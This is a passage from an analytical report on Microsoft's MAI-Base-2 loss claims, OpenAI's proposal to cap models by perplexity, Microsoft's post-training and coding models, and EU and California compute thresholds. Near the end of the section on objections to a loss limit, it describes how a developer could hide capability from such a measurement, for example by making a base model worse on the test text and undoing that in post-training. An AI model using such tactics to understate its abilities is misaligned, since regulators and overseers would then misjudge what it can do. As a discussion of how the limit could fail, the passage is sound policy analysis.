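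The claim about OpenAI is harder to check in this way. The press accounts give no exact score for GPT-5.6 Sol, and "the same ballpark" could mean slightly ahead or slightly behind. If Suleyman's figure of a quarter is right and Magic's rate applies, Microsoft's efficiency gain over OpenAI would be:

| If the loss of Sol's base model is | Microsoft's efficiency gain is about |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 8.5 |
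| 0.819 | 4.0 |
| 0.81 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 1.1 |

Microsoft's recipe could therefore be anywhere from hardly better than OpenAI's to far better and still fit a loose reading of Suleyman's phrase. The exact gains are uncertain because the rate comes from another company's models and code, but any plausible rate would give a wide range.

### OpenAI's record and the sudden drop

OpenAI's base models improved little for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

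METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which plots the losses against release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. OpenAI published only 13 losses in all, so the steeper line depends on few models.

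The acceleration is surprising because, on the curve used for scaling ladders, steady growth in compute produces smaller and smaller drops in loss. A faster drop in loss requires faster growth in compute, a better recipe, or both.

One possible cause is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and the chips it had acquired in the meantime. Outsiders usually estimate that a large run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another.

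This account fits the timing well, but it doesn't rule out help from AI. Once a backlog of human research runs out, the fall in loss should slow again, whereas AI assistance should become more effective as the models improve.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and newer models train on more code, so they may have improved on code faster than on other text. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the drop. A change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also distort the older part of the curve, if OpenAI did not correct for it. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer, for example, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 on the new scale, and the chart would hide a real improvement in GPT-4o. Microsoft's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol avoids this problem because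 both models use the newer tokenizer.

Two broader indices of AI ability show no matching acceleration. METR researchers proposed a reason on 5 December, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. They hypothesise that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer, and that loss does not capture this.

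METR's rates can be used to convert gaps in loss into time. At the faster rate, OpenAI takes about four and a half months to cover the 0.059 that separates MAI-Base-2 from the 0.76 model. At the earlier rate, it would have taken two years and eight months. Matching a rival's previous base model means much less when that rival is improving so fast. Microsoft also improved by 0.059 in about four and a half months, measured from the publication of MAI-Base-1 in June to the October announcement, so by this crude measure it is keeping pace with OpenAI.

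### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI published its losses to support a proposal for slowing AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most other methods only make use of that intelligence. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a good predictor needs few bits to record what comes next. At MAI-Base-2's loss, each token of OpenAI's code takes about 1.18 bits on average. A file of 1,000 tokens would compress to about 150 bytes, though decompressing it would also require the model.

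Pachocki concludes from this that developers should share their losses and use them in common safety standards. Kaplan (2026) summarises the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

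Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes Pachocki's essay as at least partly a response to the news that an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically assigns the right token a probability of one half. At METR's faster rate, OpenAI would move from 0.76 to that range in five to six months.

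A limit on loss would treat companies alike however much compute they needed to reach it. That is a clear advantage over a limit on compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, as a METR employee, speaking personally, pointed out in a comment reprinted by Don't Worry About the Vase. Microsoft's claims provide an example. If regulators had capped training at 10²⁶ FLOPs, the amount that Suleyman's ratio implies for Spud, OpenAI would have had to stop there. Microsoft could have used four times as much compute as it did for MAI-Base-2 and, at Magic's rate for code, lowered its loss to about 0.80.

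Suleyman wrote that Microsoft fully backed OpenAI's "transparency initiative" and would share its pre-training progress on a common held-out set. Faisal presents this as an answer to OpenAI's call for shared limits, but publishing a score doesn't commit Microsoft to stopping at a particular one. A limit needs an agreed number, a test of whether monitoring is good enough, and a way to confirm that everyone complies.

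Disclosure also suited Microsoft, because 0.819 was good publicity for a company trying to show that it could train frontier models itself. A limit could soon put the company at a disadvantage. If MAI-Base-3 improves on MAI-Base-2 by as much as MAI-Base-2 improved on its predecessor, it will reach 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's model began to produce major mathematics.

### Objections to a limit on loss

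Loss doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that The Rupture Brief cites from Kaplan's article. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3 reached 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, largely through reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers improves its results on hard problems but doesn't reduce its perplexity, as OpenAI acknowledges.

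In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much open-weight models improve without a lower base-model loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress did not require a lower loss, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent.

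If the result holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. That is a serious weakness in a plan meant to stop development at a given level, though the limit could still gain time. The true effect might be smaller, because companies that could not improve their base models would put more effort into everything else. Kaplan warns of this response and thinks that pushing developers towards reinforcement learning may be more dangerous. Lorica notes that they could also use the pause to find better training methods.

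Companies also use different test texts and tokenizers, which makes their losses hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan considers their scales incomparable. Don't Worry About the Vase replies that this matters little at first, since the trend within one company's models is already informative. Such trends are enough for disclosure, but a common limit needs one scale. Suleyman suggested bits per byte, which adjusts for different tokenizers. If tokens average four bytes, MAI-Base-2 would score about 0.30 bits per byte, but another company would still have to test its model on the same text to compare scores.

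Sharing that text is difficult. OpenAI let Microsoft report a result on its private code, but the two companies have an unusually close relationship, and OpenAI may not want to give Anthropic or Google the same access. The more companies have the text, the greater the risk that some of it ends up in training data. An independent tester could hold the text instead, but each company would then have to let the tester run its unreleased base models.

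The choice of text may matter less for tracking the whole field than for comparing two models. Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages and a third, mixed collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his estimate of 52 percent hardly changed with the collection used. This answers much of Ord's concern about code as a general measure. But results on the individual datasets within those collections agreed less well, and a close comparison such as the one between MAI-Base-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily reverse on a different text.

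Choosing the limit would be hard even with a perfect scale. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can say in hindsight that important mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, but setting a safe limit requires knowing in advance what a model will be able to do at 0.70.

While a low loss is only good publicity, the risk is that a developer tunes its model to the test. A binding limit would also give developers a reason to want a high loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It can be as capable as any other model, but its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A company could hide an improvement more subtly, for instance by making its base model slightly worse at predicting the test text and undoing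 the change in post-training. Inspectors would therefore need access to the training process as well as the final score. Kaplan's article raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

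## From the base model to released models

A base model is trained only to continue text, so it does not reliably check its work, call tools in a fixed format, or refuse requests for help with a crime. Microsoft AI has described in detail how it added these behaviors to MAI-Base-1 to make MAI-Thinking-1, but it has not published a similar account for MAI-Base-2.

### Mid-training and longer texts

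The first step after the main run was mid-training on 3.55 trillion tokens, mostly code, science and mathematics. The model still learned by predicting the next token. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, mid-training took about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, adding 12 percent to the main run's compute.

By the end of mid-training, the model could handle 262,144 tokens at once, up from 16,384 in the main run. Microsoft AI compares the new length to a 600-page document. The network's design should have made the extension easier. In many models, global attention layers mark positions by rotation, so longer texts produce angles that did not occur in training. MAI-Base-1's global layers avoid this problem because they don't mark positions, but they still have to find the right tokens among 16 times as many.

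### Reinforcement learning with three specialists

Microsoft AI began reinforcement learning without first training the model on any examples of step-by-step reasoning. Developers often use such examples to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The quickest way to get them is to have a stronger model generate them, but Microsoft's ban on distillation prohibits this.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks the answers. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from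 the problem.

A good base model therefore helps a great deal at the start. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has only an 8 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. At 5 percent, the chance rises to 34 percent. This is the best reason to expect the low loss of MAI-Base-2 to help later, provided that lower loss means more early successes.

For programming tasks, real test suites check the model's work. The model reads code, edits files, runs the tests and tries again. Microsoft AI made the coding environments deterministic, so the same actions always give the same result. It reports that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, over thousands of steps. On such a curve, going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps raises scores about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

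The team trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Each could have its own tasks and rewards, so a change to the safety reward could not harm performance in mathematics. The specialists then served as teachers for a single student model, which became MAI-Thinking-1. Combining them requires care because a real request can span more than one specialist's area, as a request for malware involves both programming and safety.

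### What MAI-Thinking-1 could do in June

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 94.5 percent on the 2026 edition of AIME, close to its 97.0 percent on the 2025 edition. The small gap is reassuring because Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives the training cut-off date as July 2025, well before the 2026 competition. On LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of competitive programming problems, it scored 87.7 percent.

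Microsoft AI describes its 52.8 percent score on SWE-Bench Pro as level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It took the other models' scores from their developers' documents, so the test conditions may have differed. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, which Microsoft AI conducted with Surge, professional raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1's answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus. These are good results for a model with 35 billion active parameters, but they did not put Microsoft in the lead.

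The model entered public preview on 12 August. Microsoft had also used the model's base for a line of coding models. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Data Card*, one of these coding models inherited its main training corpus from the MAI-Thinking-1 base, then had its own mid-training and post-training on code. The post-training included "cold-start" data, which usually means examples that prepare a model for reinforcement learning, so Microsoft does not always begin reinforcement learning without such examples.

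### The seven models of November

Microsoft announced seven more models at its Ignite conference on 17 November. They cover coding, cybersecurity, images, voice and transcription, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026). Microsoft does not appear to have said that any of them uses MAI-Base-2. The most likely candidate is MAI Code 2, the larger of two new coding models, but Microsoft AI does not name a base model on its product page, *MAI Code 2 and Flash*.

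The "2" in the name is weak evidence of a link, because Microsoft already listed MAI-Voice-2 and MAI-Transcribe-2 on its website in September, before it had announced MAI-Base-2. The timing is tight but possible, since the pre-training run ended in September and left seven to ten weeks for mid-training, reinforcement learning and testing. Microsoft's silence is slight evidence against a link. Suleyman publicised the new base model's loss five days after Ignite, in the post that Faisal reported, and a product built on the model would have been a better advertisement.

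A data card for MAI Code 2 could settle the matter. The cards give the number of training images in broad ranges, and MAI Code 1.1 Flash had fewer than a million. MAI-Base-2 trained on about 4.5 trillion distinct multimodal tokens. That is over a billion images, the highest range on the form, unless each image and its accompanying text averaged more than 4,500 tokens.

Microsoft tested MAI Code 2 on four programming benchmarks. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, lists the results next to those of Claude Opus 5.5:

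| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.1 percent. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) converts these averages into 98 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's quality and 96 percent of Opus 5.5's. The gap with Opus varies widely by test, with MAI Code 2 ahead on two and far behind on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov describes as complex work across a whole repository. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) lists reasoning across a repository among the model's strengths.

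The test conditions may also have favoured Microsoft. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), Microsoft ran all the models in its own GitHub Copilot command-line tool, without subagents (helper copies that take on parts of a task). Other developers may have tuned their models for different tools. TrustList found no independent test of MAI Code 2.

Microsoft's stronger claim is about price. *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026) gives the average cost per task for the larger models and for MAI Code 2 Flash, the smaller coding model. The costs of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are calculated from Microsoft's claim that Flash costs 65 percent as much as Luna and 20 percent as much as Haiku. Microsoft's prices include a 50 percent discount, so the last column doubles them to remove it.

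| Model | Cost per task at launch | Cost per task without the discount |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | $0.31 | $0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.76 | $0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.31 | $6.31 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | about $0.08 | about $0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | about $0.26 | about $0.26 |

Aleinikov reports that MAI Code 2 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens until 17 May 2027, and twice as much after that. If the other companies keep their prices, its saving over GPT-6.1 Sol will then shrink from 59 percent to 19 percent. Flash will cost about 30 percent more per task than GPT-6 Luna, but it averaged 61.0 percent on three tests, compared with Luna's 55.1 percent. The saving over Opus 5.5 is large at either price.

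At launch prices, MAI Code 2 saves about $6 per task compared with Opus, but on work like SWE-Atlas it fails about 14 more tasks in every hundred. If those tasks cost about the same as the average, Opus is the better choice once a failure costs more than about $42, which is well under the cost of an hour of many engineers' time. Over all four tests, the gap is only 2.1 points, so a failure would have to cost more than about $285 for Opus to be the better choice.

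Microsoft also reports that in a blind comparison of interface designs, 258 people preferred MAI Code 2's to GPT-6.1 Sol's 64 percent of the time. But TrustList notes that Microsoft has not yet tuned its coding models for basic scientific research or very long autonomous tasks, the kinds of work that a frontier base model should help with most.

Flash may reach more people than its larger counterpart. Free Copilot users can access it, and Microsoft further optimised it to create MAI Work Flash, which serves Microsoft 365 products, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026).

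### Plans for MAI-Base-2 and MAI-Base-3

Microsoft has said little about the post-training of MAI-Base-2 beyond its plan to build the next generation of models on it. The reasoning model on the company's website in November was still MAI-Thinking-1. Reinforcement learning will take more compute than before, because the model has to generate every attempt in full and MAI-Base-2 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor.

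The company has begun preparing MAI-Base-3, as IT之家 reported in October, but does not appear to have given its size or a date.

### Where safety enters

Most of Microsoft's documented safety work comes after pre-training. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI built internal safety benchmarks and trained one of the three specialists partly on safety. Its staff and independent testers also tried to provoke harmful behaviour from the model (red teaming).

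The training reward penalizes both harmful answers and needless refusals, in proportion to the harm that could result. In an invented example, a harmful answer loses 10 points and a needless refusal loses 1. Refusing then scores better on average when the chance that a request is harmful exceeds one in 11. If the penalty for a harmful answer is 100 points, that threshold falls to about one in 100. The system depends on someone judging severity well, and the model could still answer a harmful request if each step looks harmless.

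Documentation for the coding models is narrower. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* lists cybersecurity benchmarks and tests of secure coding. Microsoft ran further safety evaluations on the finished service with its filters on. These tests are relevant to customers, who also get the filters, but they don't measure how the model would behave without them, for example if someone stole the weights.

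Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation in September on a Code of Conduct for the company's models. "Humanist" is the company's term for AI that serves people and stays under their control. When it introduced MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI also said that models must not refuse legitimate requests in the name of safety. A code of conduct can shape how Microsoft post-trains models built on MAI-Base-2, but pre-training was ending or had just ended when the consultation opened.

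The documented pre-training measures concern data, and Microsoft has described them only for MAI-Base-1. The team filtered its sources and restricted the use of private customer data. It also limited repetition of text that the model seemed to be memorising, which should make the model less likely to reproduce passages word for word. None of these measures was aimed at dangerous abilities, and Microsoft AI does not appear to have described, for example, a filter for knowledge useful in making weapons.

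In its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft committed to checking its most advanced models for early signs of dangerous abilities during pre-training, afterwards, and again before release. The company does not appear to have published any such results for MAI-Base-2. The model's published loss gives outsiders some idea of its general ability, but it does not show whether the model could help someone attack a computer network.

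### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and California's SB 53 does so above 10²⁶. Both laws count later training as well as pre-training. The table below uses an estimate of 2.4 to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for MAI-Base-2. The estimate for MAI-Base-1 covers the main run plus mid-training. The last row shows the result if compute grows 3.9-fold again, as it did between the first two models.

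| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.7 × 10²⁵ | 70% | 7% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 2.4 to 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 240% to 280% | 24% to 28% |
| MAI-Base-3, if growth repeats | 9.4 to 10.9 × 10²⁵ | 940% to 1,090% | 94% to 109% |

MAI-Thinking-1 therefore probably stayed below the EU threshold, unless reinforcement learning added more than 40 percent to the compute used in all earlier training. MAI-Base-2 passed the threshold after about 21 trillion tokens, roughly 16 days into the run.

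Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as having "systemic risk", the potential for large-scale harm across the EU, unless its developer can persuade the European Commission otherwise. That would be hard for Microsoft, because it advertises its model as better than every open-weight model it tested. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Microsoft could have calculated whether its model would pass the threshold before the training run began.

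The developer must also test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, so Microsoft may not have to meet all of them for a base model it has not released. But the Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the same model, so the compute used to train MAI-Base-2 would count toward any assistant Microsoft made from it. Microsoft has not disclosed which base model it used for MAI Code 2. If it used MAI-Base-2 and offers MAI Code 2 in Europe, the full duties already apply, but they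 probably do not if it used the older base.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. MAI-Base-2 would reach the law's compute threshold only if post-training used about three times as much compute as pre-training. A developer with a model above the threshold and annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also send California summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

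MAI-Base-3 could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs in pre-training alone if compute grows as before. The law covers developers once they start training a model they intend to take past that threshold, so Microsoft would need its risk framework before the run finished. The public report would not be due until release.
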